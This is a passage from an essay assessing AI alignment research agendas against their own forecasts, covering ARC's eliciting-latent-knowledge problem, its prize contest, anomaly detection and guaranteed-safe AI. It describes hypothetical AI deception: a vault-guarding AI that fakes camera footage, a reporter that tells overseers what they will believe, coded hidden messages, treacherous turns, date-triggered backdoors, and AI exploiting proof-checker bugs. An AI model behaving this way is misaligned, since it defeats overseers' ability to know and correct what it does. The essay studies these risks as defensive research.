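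Kosoy organised both documents by problem and gave no timetable. Readers can check which problems she has solved since 2018, but not whether she is ahead of or behind her own expectations.

### How well yearly reviews work

Wentworth's reviews showed where his work had drifted from his plans, and few researchers publish this much evidence of their own shortfalls. He reported that the algorithms were missing, admitted that he had wasted months on the image editor, and lowered his odds when the field didn't develop as he had hoped.

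But he also decides what counts as progress. He opened the 2022 update by saying the plan was going "Pretty well!" and put progress on or slightly ahead of the eight-year schedule, although he had missed the one practical milestone he set for that year. He explained that theory had gone faster than expected, while conferences and training other researchers had taken up much of his time. He also warned that fast theory and slow practice could mean the theory was losing touch with reality.

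His standards for experiments also rose between the two reviews, which made his results appear to get worse. In 2022 he wrote that the experiment on handwritten digits had worked "quite well", while in 2024 he judged that the image editor had not. When a reader asked about the difference, he replied that the two had been about equally successful and that he had held the second to a higher standard.

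In 2022 Wentworth also stopped treating human values as the main target for early superhuman AI and became open to others, such as an AI that accepts correction. He defended this in *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets*, arguing that his plan was only the path he thought most likely, and that he was working on problems that would block many paths and had barely changed. Choosing research this way is sensible, but it makes the plan hard to score, because a researcher can abandon the stated goal and still be making progress on the same problems.

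The forecasts also became scarcer as the prospects got worse. The 2021 post gives odds, a date for a demonstration and a rough date for agreement in the field, while the 2025 update gives none of these. Wentworth tells new readers that the 2023 version covers everything they need to know about the current plan, but it gives no odds of success or completion date. Answering the same few questions every year, with a number for each, would make such gaps obvious.

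The 2025 update doesn't mention the failed proof either, although Wentworth and Lorell had feared only weeks earlier that it might invalidate much of their theory. They had discussed it openly elsewhere, so they weren't hiding it, but someone who read only the yearly reviews would have missed the year's biggest setback. Researchers also can't report mistakes they haven't noticed, and finding this one took two outsiders and about 20 hours of checking.

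## Eliciting latent knowledge: the hopes of 2021 and the results

Two outsiders found the flaw in Wentworth and Lorell's proof. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by Paul Christiano, invited outsiders to look for flaws from the start. In December 2021 it published a problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), along with its own failed attempts to solve it, and within weeks it was offering cash for better attempts.

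By December 2026, nobody had solved ELK as ARC posed it. ARC never set a date for a solution, but its researchers said what they hoped a year of work would achieve, and Christiano gave probabilities.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for people to operate. Part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera would show if the AI carried out that plan. The AI searches through many plans and picks one whose predicted video looks good to people.

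A video can look good because the diamond is safe, or because the AI has put a fake on the pedestal or a screen in front of the camera. People who see only the video would approve of all three outcomes. Extra cameras help for a while, but a capable enough AI might find a way to fake what all of them show.

To forecast the video accurately, the predictor must represent somewhere in its calculations that the screen is going up. This information is its latent knowledge. Christiano and his co-authors want to add a reporter, a part of the network that reads the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

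The obvious way to train a reporter is to reward correct answers about situations that people fully understand, but two very different reporters would do well under this training. A direct translator puts the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

Suppose the training set has 10,000 situations and people judged every one correctly. Both reporters get all 10,000 right, so their scores are no reason to prefer either. Then the AI considers a plan to replace the diamond with a perfect fake. The direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there. If people had made a few mistakes in the training set, the human simulator would have scored higher than the direct translator, because it would have copied those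 mistakes.

One possible fix is to penalise complex reporters. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while a direct translator needs only a dictionary between the AI's concepts and ours. If the model of human thinking takes a million numbers to describe and the dictionary takes 100,000, the penalty favours the translator. But if the AI understands the world in such an alien way that the dictionary takes ten million, the penalty favours the simulator.

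Another idea is for AI assistants to teach people enough to judge harder cases. But Christiano and colleagues want a solution that needs only slightly more computing power than training the AI without it, and explaining a discovery may take far more than making it. The AI could then know things about the vault that would take too much computing power to teach its overseers.

### Solving the worst case

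ARC treats this research as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker describes a situation in which the method produces a reporter that gives a clearly wrong answer, even though the AI's latent knowledge includes the right one. The situation only has to be possible, not likely. The builder wins if nobody can think of a counterexample after trying hard.

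This standard is very high because a method could work on every AI anyone ever builds and still lose if the breaker imagines one on which it fails. Christiano and colleagues chose it because they feared that methods suited to human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to invent new ones. The game is also quick because researchers can reject an idea on paper without spending months on an experiment.

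The standard is more lenient about questions, requiring the reporter to answer only straightforward ones, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The reporter may fail on borderline cases or on things that people have no concepts for. Christiano and colleagues thought this might be enough, because people who are safe and well informed could settle the harder questions later.

### What ARC hoped for

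"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" was optimistic about significant progress "within a year (by end of 2022)", either by getting closer to solving ELK or by understanding what made it so difficult. It saw little reason to think the research was stuck, and expected that if the research did eventually get stuck, it would be in a very different position by then.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives only Paul Christiano's estimates of the odds, on which its authors disagreed. He put the chance that a solution that works in the worst case is possible at perhaps 50%, and the chance of "major progress which qualitatively changes our picture within a year" at 25%.

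The 50% is an undated estimate of the chance that ELK has a solution, not of the chance that ARC or anyone else will find one. Finding a solution would settle the question, but even a long run of failures would leave open the possibility that one exists.

The hope for the end of 2022 does have a date, but it is easy to meet, because either coming close to a solution or better understanding the difficulty would count. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" concentrates on matching an AI's concepts to human ones, and says it is unclear whether this is 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

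### The 2022 contest

In January 2022, ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for new training methods, with a deadline of 15 February. An entry could win at least $5,000 without solving ELK, provided that none of the counterexamples ARC had already described defeated it. The top prize was for an idea that ARC had not considered and that either took a new insight to defeat or looked sufficiently promising. ARC also paid $11,000 to four people who had already made suggestions.

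In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Karnofsky (2022) encouraged others to enter. His own proposals would have won $15,000, but he couldn't collect it because he was on ARC's board. ARC received 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*.

ARC's *ELK prize results* gives final totals of 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and 24 honourable mentions worth $1,000 each. No proposal won $50,000. ARC spent $274,000 in total, and the 32 full prizes averaged about $7,800.

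These were the main prize-winning strategies and the counterexamples that defeated them:

| Strategy | Why it might favour honest answers | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward a reporter whose answers help another AI | True answers contain useful information | The reporter passes on information in code, through its answers to questions that people can't check |
| Require similar situations to get similar answers | A human simulator's answer flips suddenly when tampering becomes too quick to see | The predictor may store the world as sentences, where adding "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning |
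| Limit how much of the predictor the reporter can read | A translator needs the facts about the diamond, while a simulator needs the video | It may take less information to tell what people will believe than to tell what is true |
| Compress the predictor's calculations so that they no longer reveal what people will believe | Honest answers would still be possible | The most compact summary may come from simulating a person |
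| Alter the predictor so that one answer changes, and check that the other answers change sensibly | A translator is tied to the predictor's own picture of cause and effect | The reporter detects the alteration and invents a consistent story |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually smarter predictors | An honest reporter would need only small updates | A predictor may start using a completely new way to model the world, and a human simulator may be the easiest addition |

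The second strategy came from Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round. A robber might put a screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt and half as long on each later one. By the tenth attempt, it takes about two thousandths of a second and happens between two frames. Almost nothing about the theft has changed since the ninth attempt, so a direct translator gives almost the same answers, but a human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". The strategy is clever, but it works only if similar situations also look similar inside the predictor.

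Some of the counterexamples were more speculative than others. For example, ARC wasn't sure that any real system would have enough compute for the calculations needed to defeat the compression strategy. The contest therefore made it look harder for a bad reporter to succeed, but did not rule it out.

ARC was pleased with the number and quality of the entries, and several contained tricks or counterexamples it had not seen before. But most explored approaches it had already considered, and it admitted that it had underestimated how similar the entries would be. Nearly 200 attempts turned up few obvious ideas that ARC had missed, which is mildly encouraging about its own search but less so about how soon somebody would solve the problem.

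Whether 2022 met ARC's hopes is debatable. By the end of the year, ARC had a longer list of failed methods, with a reason for each failure, and a new line of attack. That probably counts as significant progress towards understanding why ELK is hard. It is less clear whether it was "major progress" in Christiano's sense, and the report gave no criterion for judging this. His 25% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.06 if it wasn't and 0.56 if it was.

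### From reporters to reasons

The new approach was to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, using a kind of argument weaker than a proof. In 2022 ARC released *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a paper about an open problem that ARC called central to its approach to ELK.

Mathematicians often estimate things they can't prove by assuming that two facts are unrelated until they find a connection. For example, twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Near one billion, about one number in 21 is prime. If the two numbers in a pair were prime independently of each other, about one number in 430 would start a twin pair. But a prime this large is odd, so the number two above it is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. Correcting for this and for similar effects from other small factors gives about one in 325, which agrees well with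 actual counts. This argument is convincing without a proof, but there are no general rules for what makes such an argument good. ARC wanted to find some and apply them to neural networks.

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a post by ARC, applies this idea to the vault example. Suppose researchers collect many cases in which they are sure that nobody tampered with the cameras, and then find an explanation for why the cameras keep showing a diamond. That explanation will depend on the diamond being there. Later the AI proposes a plan that would also make the cameras show a diamond, but for a different reason. A detector could raise an alarm even if nobody could say what the new reason was, so researchers would not have to translate all the AI's concepts into human ones.

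The same method might warn of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI that has behaved well suddenly turns on its overseers. Filan (2023) discussed this hope with Mark Xu, who co-wrote the report.

It is very hard to decide which new reasons should count as suspicious. David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and wrote a series of critical posts after leaving. In one, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, he imagines a robber who attacks with a swarm of tiny robots. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the attackers, and the diamond drops back into place. The camera shows a diamond for a reason that never came up in training, but the AI has done what its owners wanted. Matolcsi expected constant false alarms, perhaps whenever a robber brought a different type of drill. His colleagues expected them only in stranger cases, but they agreed that ARC needed a way to deal with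 them.

One proposal relies on the tendency of incomplete tampering to look odd. Cancelling half the actions in an honest plan may let the robber get away with the diamond, but all the cameras will show that it has gone, whereas cancelling half of a tampering plan may leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing an empty pedestal. Matolcsi thought this was clever, but pointed out that the robber might attack the cameras. An AI that defended only half of them would then produce the same mismatch, so the test would flag an honest plan. By his account, ARC had no answer to this and no working algorithm for any version of anomaly detection.

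### Estimating rare failures

ARC also began trying to estimate the probability of failures that are too rare to find by testing. If an AI does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million random tests have a 99.9% chance of missing it. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of an AI that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Ordinary testing before then would not reveal the problem, but examining the network's internal workings might.

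ARC's first experimental paper tested this on small language models with one to four layers. The task was to estimate how often a model would produce a particular rare word or word fragment. The paper compared two families of methods, which ARC describes in *Low probability estimation in language models*. Importance sampling tries inputs that are more likely to trigger the rare output, then corrects for having done so. Activation extrapolation studies the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extends the pattern to extreme ones. Importance sampling did better, although extrapolation is closer to ARC's theory. The result is weak evidence against the agenda, since this was only a first experiment.

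### A result on random networks

One ARC researcher wrote that the organisation's theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest they had seen since first interning there in 2022. Much of the recent work concerns what ARC calls the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that, for any type of network and the same amount of computing, you can estimate the network's average behaviour from its internal structure at least as accurately as by running it on random inputs.

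A single artificial neuron shows the idea. Suppose its input follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and it outputs the input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. You could estimate its average output by trying 10,000 random inputs, and you would typically be off by about 0.006. You could also calculate the average from the formula for the bell curve, which gives 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, without trying any inputs.

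The calculation has to go through the network layer by layer. Each neuron's input is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and it roughly follows another bell curve, whose average and spread you can calculate. The errors in this approximation build up, so ARC's method also tracks numbers called cumulants, which describe how the true distribution differs from a bell curve. Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, wrote in June 2026 that this beats sampling for most random networks, and he called the algorithm one of the "crown jewels" of the approach.

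It is a real result, but it is far from solving ELK. The networks have random weights, so they have learned nothing that could be elicited. Their inputs follow a simple mathematical formula, unlike camera footage or questions from users. The method also estimates an average, whereas the owner of the vault wants to know about one particular plan.

Trained networks have structure that random ones lack, and Winer acknowledged that ARC had not fully understood even one non-trivial example of how to find such structure and use it to improve an estimate. ARC had spent very little time on real-world data, though he thought the problem had recently become much more concrete. ARC also needed a mathematical definition of good behaviour to train towards, which Winer considered the most neglected part of the agenda. Anomaly detection, the part closest to the original vault problem, was "mostly on the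 back burner". He couldn't say how it would work and doubted that any of his colleagues could.

It may also never be enough to study a finished network. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no practical method can learn anything from its code beyond what the program does. ARC used a similar idea in 2022 to defeat contest entries that tried to recognise a human simulator from its internal workings. It now plans to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

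In 2026 ARC launched another contest, this time for better estimates of how random networks behave. It covers a much smaller part of the problem than the 2022 contest, which asked for a complete solution, but ARC can measure how accurate the answers are, whereas it had to judge the 2022 entries by argument.

### Criticism from a former employee

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) argues that the hardest question is what needs explaining. A language model given the word "Barack" will probably continue with "Obama". The full explanation involves American political history, which isn't in the network, so ARC would have to accept that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack" as a brute fact about the training data. But if it also accepted "the model behaves well when we ask it to" as a brute fact, the explanation would be useless for safety. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts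 ARC could accept without explanation.

He also worried about wasted effort. A model might represent the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without representing that gravity explains both. A program searching for the best explanation of the model could use all its computing time rediscovering Newton's theory and never check for deception.

ARC recommended Matolcsi's posts to its readers. In the comments, an ARC researcher basically agreed that the goal seemed "incredibly daunting and ambitious", but thought that even a partial theory of how to explain neural networks would probably be useful for something. After further discussion, the researcher accepted that ARC couldn't avoid the problem of brute facts in any realistic application.

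Christiano replied in 2026, after returning to ARC, that the plan had changed. ARC now aims to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system and to accept brute facts only about the outside data. For example, if losing its queen makes a model 96.2% less likely to win at chess against a given opponent, ARC should be able to predict that figure more accurately than by playing out games. He acknowledged that this made the agenda look much more ambitious. But ARC would also be able to tell sooner whether it was failing, because it could no longer dismiss an unexplained result as a brute fact.

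This is a good answer to the complaint that the goal was vague, but it doesn't show that the goal is achievable. Matolcsi said he was no longer following the work closely enough to respond.

A reader of *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* made a milder criticism. They liked ARC's ideas but wanted it to be less ambitious and to work more with other interpretability researchers, instead of treating its own approach as the foundation for all of theirs. ARC replied that this was probably the best critique it had received since it began working on heuristic explanations.

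The effort has also been small. The *Heuristic explanations* entry in Shallow Review, a survey of alignment research, puts it at one to ten full-time staff.

### Experiments on existing models

Other researchers, including some at AI companies with their own interpretability goals, try to extract knowledge from existing models. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that the most common approach is some version of asking the model what it thinks. This is a reasonable start, but a human simulator would pass the same test.

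A probe is a simple program that tries to read a fact directly from a model's internal activity. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues published a way to build one without giving it any correct answers. They looked for an internal signal that took opposite values for a statement and its negation, as truth must. A signal for what a particular person believes could also have this property, so the method faces the same ambiguity as the reporter in the vault example.

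In more recent experiments, researchers have trained models to keep a secret, such as a forbidden word or a guess about the user's sex, and to deny knowing it. They then try to extract the secret, for example by writing the start of the model's answer and letting it finish the sentence, or by searching the model's internal activity.

These experiments are valuable because researchers chose the secret and so can check whether a method recovered it. But this also means the secret is something people already understand. ELK is hardest when the AI has learned something that nobody knows and stores it in a form that nobody recognises. A method could recover every planted secret and still fail in that case, and researchers would have no known answer to check it against.

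### Whether a partial solution is enough

Many people would settle for less than a worst-case solution. Advanced AI may store facts such as "the diamond is gone" in a form that simple probes can find. Or weaker AI, which people can still supervise, may help solve the problem for stronger systems. Christiano and colleagues discussed both possibilities in 2021 and thought that work on the worst case would help in either one, by showing which failures to watch for and providing methods to try.

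Christiano also argued, in the abstract of a talk that Gerlach posted as *Eliciting latent knowledge*, that eliciting knowledge only in the most straightforward cases would go much of the way towards safely deploying powerful AI. He was only limiting the questions to ones where there is little doubt about what the AI knows. He was not saying that a method which works on today's models would keep working on much more capable ones.

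Christiano's later views support the practical researchers to some extent. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he guesses that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI have a 20–30% chance of breaking down before AI is broadly superhuman, which leaves a 70–80% chance that they could in principle be good enough. In a reply to a comment on that piece, he added that even then AI might well take over, because developers had not applied the methods well enough. He called this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC's.

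Christiano returned to ARC anyway, as executive director, because he thinks it has the most promising single backup plan if existing methods fail. He gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers redundant. Matolcsi, a critic, had reported that ARC's staff usually said 10–20%, so Christiano's figure is at the low end of that range. His 50% estimate in 2021 was about whether a solution to ELK exists, while the 10% is about whether ARC can find efficient explanations for trained networks in time, so the difference doesn't mean that his confidence has fallen.

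He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover only slightly, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He still considers that an exceptional return for a small organisation. He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, probably in 2027.

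## The 2023 roadmap for guaranteed-safe AI and the bet on a provable lock

ARC wants to find out what an AI knows. Researchers on guaranteed-safe AI hope to make this unnecessary by requiring a proof that the effects of whatever the AI proposes will be acceptable. The AI itself can then stay a black box.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the approach, but the approach's most specific dates come from a 2023 roadmap by David Dalrymple, a researcher usually known as davidad. The roadmap has four stages, the last due by 2029. In 2024, two people bet money on whether anyone would build a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked. The bet's first deadline is the end of December 2026.

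### A tank that can't overflow

Suppose an AI controls the pump that fills a town's water tank, which is 100 cm deep.

The world model describes what can happen. Each minute the pump adds at most 5 cm of water, and the town draws off between 1 and 3 cm. The model only sets limits on how much the town will use, without predicting the amount. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way whenever it is too complicated to predict.

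The safety specification is that the level never rises above 100 cm.

The AI proposes a rule to pump only in minutes that begin with the level below 90 cm. The verifier must check that this rule meets the specification. If a minute begins below 90 cm, the pump can raise the level to 95 cm at most, even if nobody draws water. If it begins at 90 cm or above, the pump stays off and the level does not rise. A tank that starts below 100 cm will therefore never overflow. A million minutes of testing could not prove this, because a fault might appear in the next minute.

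The proof holds only inside the model, which leaves out heavy rain and faulty level sensors. The specification also doesn't rule out the tank running dry, so an AI that never switched the pump on would pass.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors in the model. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a proof about n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a one-in-a-million chance of error per minute, the tank has at least a 99.8% chance of not overflowing in a day. Over a year, the guarantee drops to 59%. The true odds may be much better, but the proof doesn't guarantee a higher figure.

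They also grade each of the three parts by how much safety it would provide. Verifiers run from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof, short enough for people to read, that the probability of failure is below some limit. Ordinary testing is near the bottom, and they think strong guarantees need level 8 or above. They argue for theory over testing partly from the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better understanding of engineering later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade.

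### Four stages

Under Dalrymple's own plan, the Open Agency Architecture, AI systems a little short of AGI would help people build a detailed simulation of the world. Developers would then train a powerful AI inside the simulation and prove that it would avoid catastrophes. He agreed that this would be one of humanity's largest science projects but thought it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

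Gabin Kolly and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published an explanation of the plan in 2023, with an appendix written largely by Dalrymple. It included this roadmap:

| Stage | Date | Kind of date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First research projects and proofs of concept | July–September 2023 | Target | Late: no public prototype about two years on |
| First projects inside AI companies | October–December 2023 | Target | Skipped, in Segerie's view |
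| AI companies jointly agree to invest more in the plan | Late 2024 or 2025 | Target | Apparently missed |
| The same agreement | 2028 at the latest | Needed-by date | Not yet due |
| An international consortium to build the system | 2029 | Needed-by date | Not yet due |

The targets were deliberately optimistic because the roadmap assumed everything would go as fast as possible. Dalrymple chose 2029 for a political reason. He wanted the consortium in place early enough that people who favour rapid AI progress would not feel slowed down by it. He called the companies' agreement the critical step.

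Segerie reviewed the plan about two years later and found its non-technical parts on track and its technical parts behind. Dalrymple had become a programme director at ARIA, with the budget for what became Safeguarded AI, and Segerie thought he had jumped straight to the third stage. That assessment is generous, because the third stage was an agreement among AI companies. A research budget from a British government agency was real institutional progress, but not the progress Dalrymple had planned. Segerie also found international coordination an even bigger obstacle than he had expected, because governments were not seriously considering a joint AI laboratory.

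The lack of prototypes worried Segerie most, and it was his main reason for not recommending such plans more strongly to policymakers. The 2023 explanation had mentioned a demonstration in the video game Super Mario using infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy and Appel's theory for reasoners whose hypotheses may all be wrong. Segerie knew of no public version. He argued that if the demonstration was as simple as it sounded, somebody should have built it by then, and if it wasn't, people needed to know that.

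Other readers had similar doubts. One wanted small prototypes aimed at the hardest questions, such as whether anyone could run a robot factory under this scheme and prove it safe. He or she expected the prototypes to fail and thought it better that they fail early. Most of the technical work had gone into mathematical foundations instead. Another reader guessed that the simulation would take closer to 60 years than 6.

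### "Soon be technically feasible"

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, made a similar claim in *Provably safe systems* (2023) without giving a target year. They argued that building powerful AI to provably meet requirements "will soon be technically feasible".

Tegmark and Omohundro wanted powerful systems to run only software that carries a proof of its own safety, on hardware that cannot run anything else. They divided the work into four steps: discover a useful algorithm, specify what the code must do, write the code, and prove that it meets the specification. AI was already good at discovering algorithms. People would keep control of the specification, with AI helping them. Tegmark and Omohundro called the last two steps the really hard ones.

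They expected AI to manage both because proofs are hard to find but easy to check. A program of only 300 lines can check any proof in standard mathematics. AI had proved 56.5% of the theorems in a standard collection in 2020 and 82.6% in 2022. Splitting a proof into parts also greatly reduces the search. If each symbol in a proof can take two values, there are about a trillion possible 40-symbol proofs. If an AI can find a useful halfway point, it only has to search two sets of 20-symbol proofs, about two million candidates in total.

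"Soon" is too vague to score. The paper is easier to judge on its list of challenge problems, which range from automated proof to "provably valid sensors", though none of these problems has a date either.

Tegmark and Omohundro called this the only path to controllable AGI in their paper's subtitle. They based the claim on Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation a formal theory allows. They reasoned that if a computer's safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a clever enough AI may find it. The argument is sound for a formal description of a computer, but the AI runs on a physical machine, so a proof helps only if the description matches the machine.

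### Fourteen projects that should happen

*Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) turned this vision into a list of 14 projects. Some were pure software, such as translating theorems from one proof language to another. Others involved physical things, including tamper-evident sensors, a formal model of mechanical engineering and a lock.

The list was a set of recommendations, not a schedule. When a reader offered to bet against several of the projects, Omohundro declined and said he was claiming that they should happen, not that they would. He didn't think they were easy, but he saw no huge barriers. If nobody starts them, that won't prove a forecast of his wrong, but his view of the barriers would be harder to defend if people tried and made no progress.

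Goldhaber and Omohundro reported one expectation with a timeline. In July 2024, they wrote that many researchers in the area expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with PhDs in about two years. By then, an AI tool might also be able to write a verified control system in an afternoon, while a team would need a year to write an unverified one. They therefore advised people to prepare for future tools rather than work hard to build with existing ones. This advice is sensible for software, but it also gives people a good excuse to postpone prototypes.

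The 2023 roadmap also described a hopeful scenario in which groups would adapt an open AI model in 2025 to rewrite the world's software with proofs, and security holes would rapidly disappear. The holes did not disappear, but the roadmap had not presented this scenario as likely.

In the discussion that followed, a reader who had worked in cryptography pointed out that cryptographers had needed decades to define much simpler ideas of security. Another thought that achieving the whole vision would take a 5-to-10-year crash programme even with powerful AI, because people would have to change their habits and replace physical equipment. Omohundro replied that AI would do most of the work, but agreed that the human response was the main uncertainty.

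### The bet

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works on Hypothesis, a popular tool for testing software, was the reader who wanted to bet. He supported research on guaranteed-safe AI but had declined an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* because he thought the paper was too enthusiastic about formal proof and too dismissive of other methods. He chose the lock as a compact test of the whole approach. He predicted that nobody would attempt it, that its design or manufacture would fail, or that a lock-picker would open it. Ben Goldhaber took the other side of the bet.

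| Deadline | What has happened by then | Result |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | There is no formally verified design, or the proof doesn't rule out mechanical picking, or nobody has made three matching locks | Hatfield-Dodds wins |
| End of 2027 | Experts have made credible attempts to pick the lock and failed | Goldhaber wins |
| End of 2027 | Someone has picked it | Hatfield-Dodds wins |
| Either | It is unclear whether anyone made the locks, or no credible attempt to pick them took place | Draw: each gives half his stake to charity |

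The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the lock-pickers must be able to study it in advance. Hatfield-Dodds wanted three locks so that one damaged lock would not end a public challenge, and he suggested a draw if someone made only one lock. The bettors chose Raymond Arnold (username Raemon) of the website LessWrong as arbiter. He said he would probably defer to a majority vote of the site's team, since he didn't know the field well.

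Goldhaber staked $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. Ignoring draws, he would break even if the chance of success were 1 in 11, or about 9%, and would lose $450 on average if it were 5%. Taking the bet was therefore consistent with thinking the lock would probably never exist.

Goldhaber later wrote that his probability had fallen below 10%. He had expected at least one relevant project combining software and physical engineering to start within six months, and none had. He didn't concede, because he was unsure how far AI progress alone might advance the work. The public discussion of the bet mentions no verified design, let alone three finished locks. With less than four weeks left, Hatfield-Dodds looks very likely to win.

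A win for Hatfield-Dodds would show less than the stakes suggest, because under these terms he wins even if nobody tries to build the lock. Goldhaber lost confidence because nobody had started. Hatfield-Dodds had offered to discuss a bet that would count only if someone registered an attempt, which would have better tested whether a provable lock is possible. The agreed version mostly tests whether anyone cares enough to build one, which is still useful to know because the research agenda depends on people building things.

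The lock would be hard to specify even though it is so small. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds separates the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and physical reality, and finds a substantial difficulty in each gap between them. The desired property is that the lock doesn't open without the right key, and the specification has to define picking. Readers asked whether this would include an electronic key that feels its way to the right shape, or a robot arm that steals the owner's key. Trying every key is also hard to classify, since someone testing one every ten seconds would open a lock with a thousand possible keys in under three hours. The metal parts a manufacturer cuts will also never match the design exactly.

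Omohundro suggested that putting a lock's checking mechanism where a picker can't reach it might make the lock harder to pick. An ordinary lock senses the shape of the key and checks it in the same place, so a picker can feel when each pin is right. With five pins of ten positions each, a picker who gets feedback on each pin needs at most 50 tries, while one who learns only whether the whole combination is right may need 100,000.

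### AI learns to write proofs

Researchers had expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by about the middle of 2026, and by late that year it had gone well beyond that. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

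The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day after several independent checks, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A 76,000-line version appeared within a week, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that computer checks had confirmed it too.

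To trust the result, people had to trust the checker and agree that the final statement in Lean was the Riemann hypothesis, but they didn't have to read the 17 million lines. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) recommends this division of labour for overseeing AI in general, with a person checking the short, readable part of an argument and a formal system checking the long, mechanical part. People still have to decide whether the question is the right one.

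AI has also quickly become better at proving things about software. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, the same title as the list of projects, Tegmark reported that AI's success rate at proving that existing code meets its specification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. He also described a harder task, "vericoding", in which a person writes only the specification and AI writes both the code and the proof. AI succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Dafny's rate is probably higher partly because Dafny does some of the proving automatically. Tegmark said work was under way to verify the messaging app Signal.

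These are the two steps that Tegmark and Omohundro had called really hard in 2023, so their optimism on this point was justified. But the progress owed little to the guaranteed-safe AI roadmap. Theorem proving appeals to AI companies because a computer can check the answers automatically, which makes it excellent training material. Investors were also putting tens to hundreds of millions of dollars into formal methods by 2026, according to *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* (2026).

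The two specialists who wrote that piece, Max and Thomas, worry about bugs in the checkers. One company founder had used a bug in Lean to publish a fake disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of numbers, while promoting a different checker. Reviewers could see the trick, but training an AI to get proofs past a checker may also train it to exploit bugs that nobody has noticed. Max and Thomas bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-written proof of a significant result would fool experienced Lean users for at least 48 hours. Max thinks it will happen. Thomas expects more bugs but thinks Lean gives its users enough ways to inspect a suspicious proof. Others are trying to build a version of Lean's checker with its own proof of correctness.

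### Why proofs about neural networks are harder

Ordinary software consists of instructions that people chose for a reason, and a proof can be based on that reasoning. A neural network consists of learned numbers, and proofs about it tend to be either useless or require too much computation.

One method tracks the range of values that each quantity in a calculation could take. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and a program computes x − x. The answer is always 0, but a simple range calculation treats the two copies of x as unrelated and gives a range of −1 to 1. Over the many steps in a large network, such errors can grow until the range covers every possible output. Tracking how the quantities depend on each other gives tighter ranges, but tracking every dependency would take an impossible amount of computing.

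In 2023, supporters of Dalrymple's plan saw encouraging progress, noting that the best methods had gone from verifying about a hundred neurons in 2017 to a million in 2022. But *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* (2025), by the editor of a newsletter on guaranteed-safe AI, calls proving a neural network correct a "nonstarter". Its main evidence is a 2024 attempt to find compact proofs about tiny language-model-style networks. The work required still grew almost as the cube of the network's width, so a network ten times as wide would need nearly a thousand times as much.

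Tegmark and Omohundro had planned to avoid this problem by having neural networks discover useful methods and AI rewrite those methods as ordinary code that can be verified. Omohundro added in the 2024 discussion that an AI that can't prove its plan safe "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting".

One reader replied that such a rule would make AI products cripplingly uncompetitive if it covered every dangerous use. This is a serious objection, because nobody has shown that all of a powerful network's skill can be turned into readable code. Networks translate between languages, for example, far better than any handwritten program. If only part of a network's skill can be converted, companies will have to choose between a weaker system with a guarantee and a stronger one without.

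### Models of the world and definitions of harm

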